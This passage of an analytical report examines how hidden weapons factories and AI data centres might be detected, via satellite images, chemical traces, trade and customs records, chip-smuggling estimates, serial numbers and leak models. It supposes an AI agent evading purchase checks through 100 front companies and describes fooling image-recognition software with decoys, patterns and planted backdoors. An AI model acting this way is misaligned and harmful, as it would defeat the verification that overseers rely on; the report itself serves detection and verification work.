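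National electricity totals are even less revealing. Wasil and colleagues describe how economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported economic growth to argue that officials exaggerated the growth. The same comparison might expose a secret aluminium smelter, but not 64 drone plants using 200 kW each, the number at which the balance of power shifted in the earlier example. Together they would use about 13 MW, less than 0.03% of demand in a country that averages 50,000 MW.

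A foreign government usually can't see individual electricity meter readings unless it steals the records. A builder can generate its own power, or put the factory inside a power station. Koopmanschap and Barten add that policies encouraging data centres to supply their own electricity may make off-grid industrial sites look normal.

### Traffic, digging and vibration

Vehicles outside a building show that people are there, but the Federation of American Scientists doesn't regard them as significant evidence of what the people are doing. Shipments are also easy to miss. A plant that makes 2,000 small drones a month fills only about six large lorries a year with finished drones. If each lorry stands outside for an hour, a satellite that passes once a day might well miss all six. Traffic is more useful once analysts suspect a site, as they did at Fordow in Iran.

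Digging underground produces spoil, the excavated earth and rock. Wasil and colleagues cite the Open Nuclear Network, a research group that used commercial images to reveal new tunnelling and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. The size of a spoil heap also gives a rough measure of the space below. Broken rock takes up about 50% more space than solid rock, so a heap of 60,000 cubic metres suggests a cavity of about 40,000 cubic metres. That is enough for 8,000 square metres of floor with five-metre ceilings. A builder can make this estimate unreliable by carting the rock away or using it in a road.

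Seismic sensors pick up ground vibrations from digging or heavy machines. In 1978, South Korea found a North Korean tunnel beneath the border after detecting an underground explosion. A defector had already told the South Koreans roughly where to listen, which fits how Koopmanschap and Barten describe seismic and acoustic sensing, as a way to confirm a suspicion. The sensors have to be close to the site, and soft mountings under the machines may prevent detection.

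Underwater sound has similar limits. Electrical transformers hum at twice the frequency of the mains supply, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating sensor could detect this hum from a 150–200 MW underwater data centre 5 to 20 km away. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum, so it would be weak evidence of a data centre. There is no well-documented case of searchers finding a hidden factory by vibration or sound alone.

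### Air, water and soil samples

Chemical traces can be much more specific than heat or power use. An international treaty required every country to stop producing CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, by 2010. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions had been rising again for about five years. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace around half of the increase, and possibly more, to eastern China, where campaigners had found factories using the gas to make insulating foam. Emissions fell after China tightened enforcement.

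This was a success against an industry hiding from the law, but it was slow. Air measurements could narrow the source to a couple of provinces, and investigators on the ground had to find the factories. An arms industry that doubled every year would have grown about 32-fold in the five years before the first report.

Missile production leaves traces too. In 1997, Californian water suppliers found perchlorate, a component of solid rocket propellant, in water from the Colorado River and traced it to plants near Las Vegas, hundreds of kilometres upstream. Nuclear material is very hard to clean up. Iran refitted a workshop in Tehran before it let IAEA inspectors take samples there in 2003, but the inspectors still found particles of highly enriched uranium.

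Small drones offer much less to sample, because workshops that assemble them from bought motors and circuit boards release almost nothing unusual. The military explosive RDX barely evaporates, so sensors downwind would be unlikely to detect it. It persists in soil and groundwater around ammunition plants, but a searcher has to get close to collect a sample. Finding RDX beside a declared ammunition plant would not prove secret production. Factories that make general-purpose robots have no chemical trace that distinguishes them from other engineering works.

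### The search for hidden data centres

The best-studied recent search for hidden industrial sites is the search for AI data centres. Researchers measure a centre's size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the AI computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find a centre larger than about 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 MW of power use) if nobody is trying to hide it.

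The main clue is cooling equipment. A 10 MW data centre can fit into 2,000 square metres but needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled machines. Cooling towers beside a small building are unusual: in the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A smaller centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the air-cooled units found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

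Koopmanschap and Barten support this limit with a test by Joshua Clymer, who built a classifier to identify data centres in satellite images. It found every centre above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which used 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

That is very little evidence for a precise limit. A classifier that found half of all small centres would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results fit a limit of 4 MW as well as one of 10 MW. The case for 10 MW comes mostly from engineering, since cooling towers are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. Finding every large centre in a small sample also doesn't prove that the classifier would never miss one. If the sample had 30 large centres, the true miss rate could still be nearly 10%.

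Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They are much less confident about deliberately hidden sites. They think a hidden centre of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to build, but they cannot rule out hidden centres of between 10,000 and 100,000.

Searchers usually turn to images only after other sources have pointed them to a site. The research organisation Epoch AI looks for large data centres in news reports, permits and company documents, then checks them against satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, though it was looking only for large sites and some of the remaining chips have no known owner. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*,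 Epoch AI warns that some centres are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that many sites under 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing.

Once analysts know where a data centre is, they can estimate its size. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts one site in Nebraska at 237 MW and 199,000 H100-equivalents, using satellite images, a model of its cooling equipment, regulatory filings and information about chips. The margin of error can be large. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch AI's method gives between 200 and 500 MW for xAI's Memphis site, while the published figure is 300 MW.

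In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) recommend tracking AI chips rather than searching for rogue data centres, which they consider too difficult to find. This may be sensible for data centres, but a drone factory has no single component as expensive and as hard to replace as an advanced AI chip.

### Why factories are harder to recognise

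Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre turns into heat in a small space. A data centre using 10 MW in 2,000 square metres produces 5,000 watts of heat per square metre. A drone workshop of the same size using 200 kW would produce 100 watts per square metre, which ordinary ventilation could remove, so there would be no cooling towers to find.

A factory is also easier to disguise than a data centre. A drone workshop, for example, is already an ordinary industrial building. Teague and colleagues think it would be simpler to disguise a data centre as such a building than to put it underwater, since workers and deliveries would attract no attention.

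Some parts of an arms industry have a recognisable layout. Plants that handle explosives usually spread small buildings far apart and put earth banks between them, so that an accident in one does not destroy the rest. Large rocket motors need test stands, where firings leave scorch marks. Smelters and forges give off a lot of heat. Searching for these sites from space is more promising than searching for final assembly, but a state may have many legitimate sites of each kind.

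### Ten hidden plants among a million buildings

As in the earlier example of 100,000 factories, a single test produces mostly false leads, but further tests can remove many of them. Suppose a country has a million industrial and commercial buildings, ten of which conceal weapons plants. A test that detects 90% of hidden plants and has a false-alarm rate of 1% would find nine of the ten, but it would also flag about 10,000 other buildings.

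Searchers can apply a second test to the buildings that failed the first, and then a third. The table assumes that the tests are equally good and that their errors are independent.

| Buildings flagged by | Hidden plants | False leads |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 9 | About 10,000 |
| Two tests | About 8 | About 100 |
| Three tests | About 7 | About 1 |

The extra tests matter because searchers have to investigate each lead. A team that could check 20 buildings a week would need almost ten years to get through 10,000 leads, but only about five weeks for 108. With the shorter list, however, searchers would miss about two of the ten plants, or about three if they added the third test. If they instead investigated every building that failed any of the three tests, they would almost certainly find all ten, but they would also have about 30,000 false leads.

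The calculation assumes that the tests' false alarms are independent, which is hard to achieve. Working through the night could make a bakery look suspicious in a thermal image, on a power meter and in a count of night-time deliveries. Suppose all three tests flag 1,000 innocent buildings like this. Each test could still have an overall false-alarm rate of 1%, but together they would leave about 1,000 false leads instead of one, and fewer than one lead in a hundred would be a hidden plant. If such buildings accounted for all 10,000 of the first test's false alarms, the second and third tests would remove none of them.

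Several tests can also miss the same plants. If five of the ten plants were in old mines with their own generators, thermal images, night lights and electricity records might all miss them. The three tests would find about 70% of the other five, or three to four plants. Searchers might not realise how many they were missing, because they would have measured the 90% detection rate on plants they already knew how to find.

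These figures are also generous, because nobody has shown that any method in this section can detect 90% of small drone workshops with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Images are more useful when searchers can follow them up on the ground, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends satellite and infrared images especially in combination with inspections of suspect sites.

### Software that reads satellite images

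No team of people could examine a million buildings every week, so any large search will need software. Computers are already good at noticing changes, such as a new roof or a cleared field, but less good at deciding what a building is for. The Federation of American Scientists describes automated detection of data centres as "primarily conceptual" for now, because it would need many training images and data centres resemble other industrial buildings. Clymer's classifier is a useful start, but it sorted a small set of images, which is much easier than searching a whole country.

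Software can also miss sites that look different from those in its training images. American data centres usually have outdoor electrical substations, but those in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates may have them indoors, so a program trained only on American sites could miss them. There are no confirmed examples of covert AI-run arms factories to train on. Developers would have to use declared arms plants, which may look quite different, or train the software to recognise suppliers such as explosives plants and forges.

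A builder can mislead software in ways that might not fool a person. In 2023, Russia covered the wings of parked bombers with car tyres, and an American military official later said that this makes it hard for image-recognition programs to identify the bombers as aircraft. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026), an article on threats to machine analysis of satellite images, cites experiments with printed patterns that cause programs to overlook objects seen from above. It also cites work on backdoors, hidden faults that an attacker plants in a program during training. The program works normally until it meets a particular mark in an image. Interference can also spoil radar images, though it may reveal that somebody in the area has something to protect.

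Decoys make the base-rate problem worse. In the example above, three independent tests left about seven hidden plants and one false lead. If the builder made 50 empty buildings look as suspicious as the real plants, the tests would flag about 36 of them, and only one lead in six would be a real plant. A convincing decoy needs heat, power use and deliveries, but the builder can imitate these with a few heaters and a van, which cost much less than a factory.

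An attacker who breaks into an image archive might erase a building from an image. Analysts can guard against this by comparing images from several operators, because other satellites would still photograph the building. Comparison does not help against a false roof or a decoy, which every satellite would photograph the same way.

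## Tracing components, trade and money

A workshop that looks too ordinary to identify in satellite images still has to buy parts, and its purchases leave records with sellers, shippers, customs offices and banks. Investigators can use these records to follow a suspicious order or to check whether manufacturers have made more of a part than its known users can account for.

### Following a bottleneck item

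To look for missing parts, investigators choose a bottleneck item, count how many the world makes, match them to known users, and investigate the remainder. Suppose makers of thermal cameras, the bottleneck in an earlier example, sell 500,000 suitable cameras a year, and investigators use sales records to match 470,000 of them to carmakers, fire brigades, security firms and known military buyers. They then find 12,000 of the other 30,000 in distributors' warehouses and trace 10,000 to small businesses. The last 8,000 could equip at most 8,000 drones, or four months' output from a plant that makes 2,000 a month. Even if nobody finds these cameras, investigators know the most that a hidden industry could have built with that year's supply.

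The ceiling is too low if investigators have missed a camera maker or if a known user passes cameras on. A fire-equipment firm that buys 5,000 cameras and quietly resells 2,000 still counts as using all 5,000. Investigators therefore have to check some of the known users too.

Production is easiest to count when there are few producers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processor chips, that only three firms make the fast memory used with AI chips, and that a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that governments collect several years of sales records from chip and server makers and compare them with the computing clusters that owners declare. Foreign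 inspectors would check samples of the records. Scher and colleagues argue that even a classified government project probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. This is plausible for advanced chips, but too many factories make drone motors for anyone to count them all.

### Customs records from both ends

A legal shipment between two countries should appear in the customs records of both. If the importing country records much more arriving than the exporting country records leaving, somebody may have hidden the goods' real destination when exporting them.

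Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes such a gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled AI chips. Import figures usually include freight and insurance, but these add only a few per cent, far too little to explain the gap. Indirect shipping might explain more of it. If a server assembled in Malaysia goes to China through Singapore, China may record it as Malaysian while Malaysia records a sale to Singapore. Investigators would need records of individual shipments to tell how much of that trade was legitimate.

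The comparison works partly because Chinese importers had little reason to lie. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), selling these chips inside China is legal even though exporting them there breaks American rules. A government secretly arming itself could falsify its import figures, leaving investigators with only the exporters' records.

A sudden rise in trade is weaker evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. Some of these systems could have been bound for China, but Malaysia was also building data centres and assembling servers for export. TrendForce (2025) reports that the American server maker Super Micro had opened a plant in Johor, Malaysia, that could ship up to 5,000 racks of servers a month.

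Records of individual shipments can identify the companies involved. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) identified six shipments worth $642,060. Together, the two sets of shipments are worth less than half a per cent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS acknowledges that its count almost certainly understates the trade, because it includes only chips named in the documents. Smugglers often avoid naming the chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the American think tank CNAS, cites sellers who labelled their shipments as tea or toys.

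### Company registries and bank reports

Once investigators have a company's name, they may be able to find out from a registry who owns it, when it was founded and where it claims to operate. A month-old firm with no staff that orders $5 million of machine tools deserves a closer look. So does a firm that shares a director and a postal address with 40 others.

A company's real owners can hide behind other companies. C4ADS examined Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, and found a network of owners who may have ties to China. Registries also vary greatly in what they require. In March 2025, the US Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report their real owners to it.

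Banks see payments that never appear in customs data, and many countries require them to report suspicious ones. In 2023, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit said that such reports had described nearly $1 billion of suspected evasion of export controls on Russia. But American banks and other firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports that year, mostly about ordinary fraud and money laundering. Banks also rarely see the goods, so a payment for missile sensors invoiced as "electronic parts" looks like thousands of others.

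Bank reports are most useful against a company or faction that its own government is trying to find. A state that builds in secret can tell its banks not to report its payments, though it may still have to pay foreign suppliers through banks it doesn't control.

### Taking captured weapons apart

Investigators can also start with a finished weapon and work backwards. They photograph the markings on its parts, ask each manufacturer which distributor bought that batch, and ask the distributor who bought it next. Often they can trace a part no further than a distributor that sold the same part to hundreds of customers.

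A Reuters investigation published in July 2025 traced the engines of Russia's Garpiya attack drone to a Chinese manufacturer. After Western governments sanctioned the manufacturer, another Chinese company began shipping the engines to Russian front companies, described as "industrial refrigeration units". Each Garpiya needs one engine, so a full set of shipping records could have given a good estimate of drone output. Reuters relied on contracts, invoices and customs papers, without which the engines would have been hard to find among the real refrigeration equipment that China sells to Russia.

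Teardowns also show how common foreign parts are. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that the 549 drones and missiles Russia launched in one attack in October 2025 contained more than 100,000 foreign-made components, or nearly 190 per weapon. Most were probably cheap electronics with many innocent buyers. Also in 2025, Ukrainian specialists found an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer sold to robotics firms and hobbyists, in a downed Russian drone. The find showed what the drone might be able to do, but not who had bought the computer.

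The main difficulty with a hidden industry is getting a weapon to examine. Russia's drones leave wreckage in Ukraine every night, but a secret stockpile may leave none until it is used in a war. Until then, investigators would need debris from a test, a seized shipment or a stolen sample.

### Estimating output from serial numbers

If a factory numbers its weapons 1, 2, 3 and so on, a handful of captured weapons is enough for a rough estimate of how many it has made. Let k be the number of weapons examined and m the highest serial number among them. The estimate is

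total ≈ m + m/k − 1

Suppose investigators examine five drones and the highest serial number is 240. The estimate is 240 + 48 − 1 = 287. The sample is missing 235 of the numbers up to 240, an average of 47 for each drone examined. The run of unseen numbers above 240 is probably about as long as the average run below it, so the formula adds 47.

An estimate based on five drones is very uncertain. If the factory had made 437, there would still be about a 5% chance that five drones drawn at random would all have numbers no higher than 240. With 20 drones and the same highest number, the estimate would fall to 251, and the production total that gives a 5% chance would fall from 437 to about 279.

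Allied economists used this kind of analysis in the Second World War. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie, 1947) compares their estimates of monthly German tank production with conventional intelligence estimates and with German records captured later.

| Month | From serial numbers | Conventional intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
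| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The serial-number estimate was 39% too high in the first of these months but within 10% in the other two. Conventional intelligence was between four and eight times too high. The analysts could also estimate production from parts. In 1944, they used mould numbers on 64 road wheels from two Panther tanks to estimate that 270 Panthers were built that February. German records later showed 276.

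The method fails if the serial numbers don't form one unbroken sequence. Suppose each of 50 workshops has made 40 drones and numbers them from 1. If the highest number on five captured drones is 34, the estimate would be about 40, when the true total is 2,000. Two drones with the same number would reveal the mistake, but investigators might need a larger sample to find a matching pair. A builder can also skip numbers to look stronger, start each year at a random point, or issue random codes and keep the key in a database. All of these tricks were possible before AI, though AI could keep the records consistent across many sites.

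The sample must also be reasonably random. If all five drones came from one early delivery, the highest serial number would be of little use for estimating later production. Serial numbers on bought parts are harder for the builder to control, but they help to estimate weapon output only if the part goes into nothing else. A serial number on an ordinary motor mostly reflects how many motors its maker has sold.

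### The material balance

Inspectors who can enter a factory, or obtain honest records from it, can check whether anything has left unrecorded. They calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Receipts include anything the factory has made. If nothing is missing and every measurement is perfect, the answer is zero. In practice it is almost never zero, so inspectors have to decide how large a gap is suspicious.

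Suppose a factory makes 10 million battery cells a month, and the measurement error in its monthly balance has a standard deviation of 50,000 cells. To limit false alarms to 5%, inspectors should raise an alarm only when more than about 82,000 cells seem to be missing. If somebody diverts exactly 82,000, measurement error will push the apparent gap below that threshold half the time. Inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting a diversion only if it is at least about 165,000 cells, twice the threshold.

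If each drone takes 12 cells, 165,000 cells a month would supply almost 14,000 drones, the output of about seven plants. In an earlier example, an industry that doubled every three months had to be found by the time it had four plants. Four plants would use 96,000 cells a month, which the test would have only about a 61% chance of detecting.

Inspectors can detect smaller diversions by adding up a year of monthly balances. If each month's errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and a steady diversion of about 47,500 cells a month, enough to supply two plants, becomes detectable with the same confidence. But an industry that doubles every three months would grow sixteenfold in that year. Also, errors in the same direction every month don't cancel out, so a counting machine that always reads half a per cent high would create an apparent loss of 600,000 cells in a year.

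A dishonest factory can cheat more simply by exaggerating its waste. If it reports that 5% of its cells were faulty when the true figure was 4%, it can remove 100,000 cells a month without leaving a gap in the balance. Inspectors would have to count the scrap as well. Even an honest factory has about a 46% chance of setting off at least one false alarm in 12 monthly tests.

Nuclear inspectors have had the same difficulty with plutonium, even though it is measured far more carefully than batteries. In 2003, Japan reported that its Tokai reprocessing plant had a cumulative shortfall of 206 kg of plutonium, more than 25 significant quantities. Japan later reduced the figure to 59 kg after recalculating how much plutonium the plant had received and how much it had lost in waste, and nobody showed that any had gone into weapons.

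Megaspeed is the closest recent equivalent for AI chips. Epoch AI, citing Bloomberg, notes that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips after its founding in 2023, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is too large to be a counting error, but some of those chips may have been in storage or on their way to a customer. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled.

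### How many AI chips have a known owner

AI chips are the best current test of the whole procedure, because few firms make them and buyers pay tens of thousands of dollars for each. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million belong to other owners. These figures are probably H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, since *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts total sales from 2022 to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents.

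Most of the "other" owners are familiar kinds of organizations. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own chips, and scientific laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

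That limit depends on accurate bookkeeping. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April 2026 its researchers found an error in how they had subtracted the computing power owned by the software company Oracle. The error had inflated the "other" category by about a million H100-equivalents, as much as the entire unexplained remainder. Sales dates can also mislead, because chipmakers usually record a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, weeks or months before the chips are in use in a data centre. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only the five largest designers, and its figures for Nvidia start in 2022.

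An investigator who counted only recent sales would miss older stocks, so the count needs an opening figure, as a material balance does. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a report that the Chinese trading firm High-Flyer had acquired more than 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips by mid-2022, before the United States restricted their export.

More recent figures show more clearly where the chips are, but they quickly go out of date. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that newly sold computing power doubles every nine months. If counts always miss 5% of it, the missing amount will double about as quickly.

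Even a perfect count of chip owners might not help much in finding a hidden arms industry, because the builder may need only a few chips or a rented account. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents are available to rent, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not who uses them.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

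CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate extrapolates from a few known cases. CNAS modelled shell companies that buy small batches from resellers, and real cloud companies that buy in bulk and send part of each order to China. It then varied the number of firms and the size of their orders over thousands of simulations. As a separate check, it found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese websites. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers the sellers' figures unreliable.

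Epoch AI updated the estimate in April 2026. It puts the 2024 figure at 169,000 chips, with a 90% range of 66,000 to 440,000. For 2024 and 2025 together, its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total computing power.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. First, it added up court cases and press reports about chips that left legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by how much each sold, which gave 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the second calculation uses CNAS's main assumptions.

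The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, with a median of 25%. The true amount would be 1.25 times the known amount if they had detected 80%, and ten times if they had detected 10%. Epoch AI based its range partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little to do with chip smuggling. For a secret drone industry, there would be even fewer known cases to extrapolate from.

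Some of the known diversion cases are very large. American prosecutors accuse Super Micro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a company that had no room to store or use so many. If an expensive product with few makers can be diverted on that scale, smaller and cheaper components should be much easier to obtain without being traced.

### AI agents that place many small orders

Many customer checks start with the size of the order. In a case Epoch AI cites, a $120 million chip order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to make sure the equipment was properly installed. An AI system buying for a hidden factory could avoid such attention by keeping every order small.

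Suppose the factory needs 10,000 thermal cameras a year and sellers ask questions only about orders of 100 or more. The AI could set up 100 companies, each buying 20 cameras five times a year. It could run that many firms cheaply, and no seller would see an order large enough to question.

If makers report all their sales, the total will still include the 10,000 cameras even when the orders are split, and investigators will still have to explain who uses them. But when yearly sales normally vary by 15,000, as in the earlier example, a rise of 10,000 will probably go unnoticed. A count of cameras by user would have to be accurate to within about 2% to reveal it.

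The 100 companies would also have things in common. They all need bank accounts, registered owners and places to receive deliveries, and the cameras must eventually reach the same few workshops. American banks already look for similar patterns in cash deposits. They must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime, so they watch for customers who repeatedly stay just below the limit. Camera makers could look for linked purchases if they pooled their sales records, perhaps through a government office so that competitors did not see one another's customers.

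A useful customer check covers who owns the buyer, what the buyer will do with the goods, and whether it could plausibly use that many. This should catch companies that exist only on paper, especially if somebody visits the address. It is less likely to catch a working business that uses most of what it buys and diverts a tenth. AI could also produce false contracts and pose as a manager on a video call, so checks based on documents or conversation will probably become less reliable.

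Identifying the AI agent solves a smaller part of the problem. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, attaches a digitally signed record of the customer's authorisation to a purchase an AI agent makes. The seller can then confirm that a real account holder approved the order, but cannot tell what the goods are for or whether the account holder is a front.

Rented computing needs its own checks, because no goods cross a border. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses American computing power without a scheme that makes providers identify their customers. For chips bought outright, CNAS recommends that exporters notify the government of every export and change of owner, and that designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China, which was not possible with bearings or explosives.

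### What monitoring costs ordinary commerce

Checking a buyer adds proportionally less to the cost of an expensive order. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a $5,000 investigation of the buyer would add about 1% to the price. For an order of 12 thermal cameras at $300 each, the same investigation would cost more than the cameras.

Suppose the 500,000 cameras sold each year go to 50,000 customers, 100 of whom are fronts, and a basic check costs $200 per customer, catches 80% of fronts and wrongly flags 2% of honest buyers. It would flag 80 fronts and about 1,000 honest buyers. If a closer look at each cost $5,000, the two rounds of checks would cost about $15 million a year, a tenth of the market's $150 million in sales. Honest buyers would also have to wait for approval. Sellers could save money by checking only customers who bought more than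 50 cameras a year, but the AI could then stay under that limit by setting up 200 companies instead of 100.

Wider rules can burden whole industries. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025, and TrendForce said Wiwynn was particularly exposed because it had the largest manufacturing presence there of any Taiwanese server maker. Governments also have to pay people to read what companies report. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made $140 million from three cases, while the American export-control agency had $55 million a year for enforcement.

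Spending more would probably pay off for advanced chips, where a single large case can bring a fine of over $200 million. For common drone parts, strict checks might drive buyers to makers in countries that don't require them, and investigators would lose the sales records they hoped to use.

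## Human sources, intercepted communications and AI records

Sales records might show that a scooter company bought 8,000 thermal cameras, but not why it bought them. To learn what a factory is for, investigators usually need to find somebody who knows the plan or obtain messages and files in which people discuss it.

### What people, messages and stolen files can show

Agents and defectors can explain a programme's purpose because they have heard others discuss it. In August 1995, Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then gave inspectors hundreds of thousands of pages of documents and admitted that it had loaded biological agents into bombs and missile warheads. Kamel also told inspectors that Iraq had since destroyed its banned weapons. This turned out to be largely true, though many governments doubted it.

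Interception can catch people stating their intentions. In 1917, Britain decoded a telegram in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Even when eavesdroppers can't read a message, they can often see who sent it, when and to whom, and so link supposedly unrelated workshops.

Stolen files can be more precise than anyone's memory. Israel reportedly copied photographs of Syria's hidden reactor from an official's computer in Vienna. In 2018, its agents took an archive from a Tehran warehouse. The archive described a plan to build five nuclear warheads, but the plan was about 15 years old, so the files were better evidence of Iran's earlier intentions than of its intentions in 2018.

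A government that has prepared its civilian plants for conversion may not yet have decided to convert them, in which case there is no decision to discover. The eventual decision could involve only a handful of people, and a spy in the factory would learn of it only when the new orders arrived.

### A model of how secrets leak

Davidson and colleagues argue that a weapons programme staffed by AI would have no employees to blow the whistle. One way to test how much this matters is a formula from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, for the chance that insiders expose a secret within t years:

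chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

N is the number of insiders, and p is each insider's chance of exposing the secret in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one insider does so in a year.

If p is 0.000004, a programme with 10,000 insiders has about a 32% chance of being exposed by leaks within ten years. Replacing 99% of those people with machines would leave 100 insiders and reduce the chance to 0.4%.

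Grimes estimated p from three American scandals by assuming that each secret had reached a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out, then solving for p.

| Secret | Assumed insiders | Years to exposure | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, a mass surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 |
| Tuskegee, a study that withheld syphilis treatment | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 |
| Faulty forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

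The arithmetic is correct, but Grimes used the lowest value to favour the conspirators. The FBI value is 60 times higher and raises the chance of exposure in ten years with 100 insiders from 0.4% to 21%. To keep the risk below 5%, a builder could employ 1,257 people with the lowest value but only 21 with the highest.

Grimes's *Correction* (2016) changes the estimated risk of a leak from a growing industry. His original equations for a changing number of insiders treated the final workforce as if it had been there from the start. The corrected version adds up the risk year by year. In an earlier example, an industry grew from 4 plants to 64, and from 50 fitters and electricians to 800, which takes four years if it doubles every year. With the FBI value of p, the original method gives a 51% chance of a leak and the corrected one gives 22%. The two methods agree when the number of insiders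 is constant, so the figures of 32% and 0.4% are unchanged.

The formula also caps the chance of exposure in the first year at 63%, even for a programme with a million careless insiders, because the part in square brackets can never exceed 1. This cap makes little difference for small programmes. The choice of p matters much more, and a critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called Grimes's values for it "completely unsupportable".

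### What the model leaves out

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that nobody knows how many secrets have never come out. If Grimes could have included them, his estimate of p would have been lower. However, his headcounts bias the estimate too low. He counted all National Security Agency staff as insiders on PRISM, and if only 300 had known about it, p would be 100 times higher.

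The three cases also have little in common with a secret factory. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals. The FBI chemist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the faulty work before the scandal became public. A real programme may therefore stay secret despite many complaints and rumours, although in the model, any leak exposes it.

Grimes considered only insiders who give the secret away, and the most important omission is outsiders trying to discover it. Foreign intelligence services look for employees with debts or grievances, offer them money and tap their phones. They also have good reason to keep quiet about what they learn, so a programme can look secret for years after a rival has found it.

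Suppose outsiders discover programmes at a rate of 5% a year, regardless of how many people work on them. At the lowest value of p, the chance of discovery within ten years is then about 59% with 10,000 insiders and 40% with 100. Automation reduces the risk by a third instead of nearly eliminating it. The 5% is only an illustration, and a weak intelligence service working against a police state might do much worse.

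Even with few workers left, the leaders who ordered the programme and their closest aides would still know its purpose. But a small staff is easier to vet, pay well and watch. Hagen also cites an account by Fletcher Prouty, the liaison between the American military and the CIA in the early 1960s, of how planners divided secret operations so that any one leak would reveal little.

A programme that replaces its engineers with AI will have former engineers who could reveal its work. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's secret nuclear plant at Dimona, lost his job there in 1985. The next year he gave the *Sunday Times* photographs from inside the plant, and experts who examined his evidence concluded that Israel could have built more than 100 nuclear weapons. Automation would probably make volunteers like him much rarer, but it would do less to stop a rival from recruiting someone.

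### Whistleblower schemes

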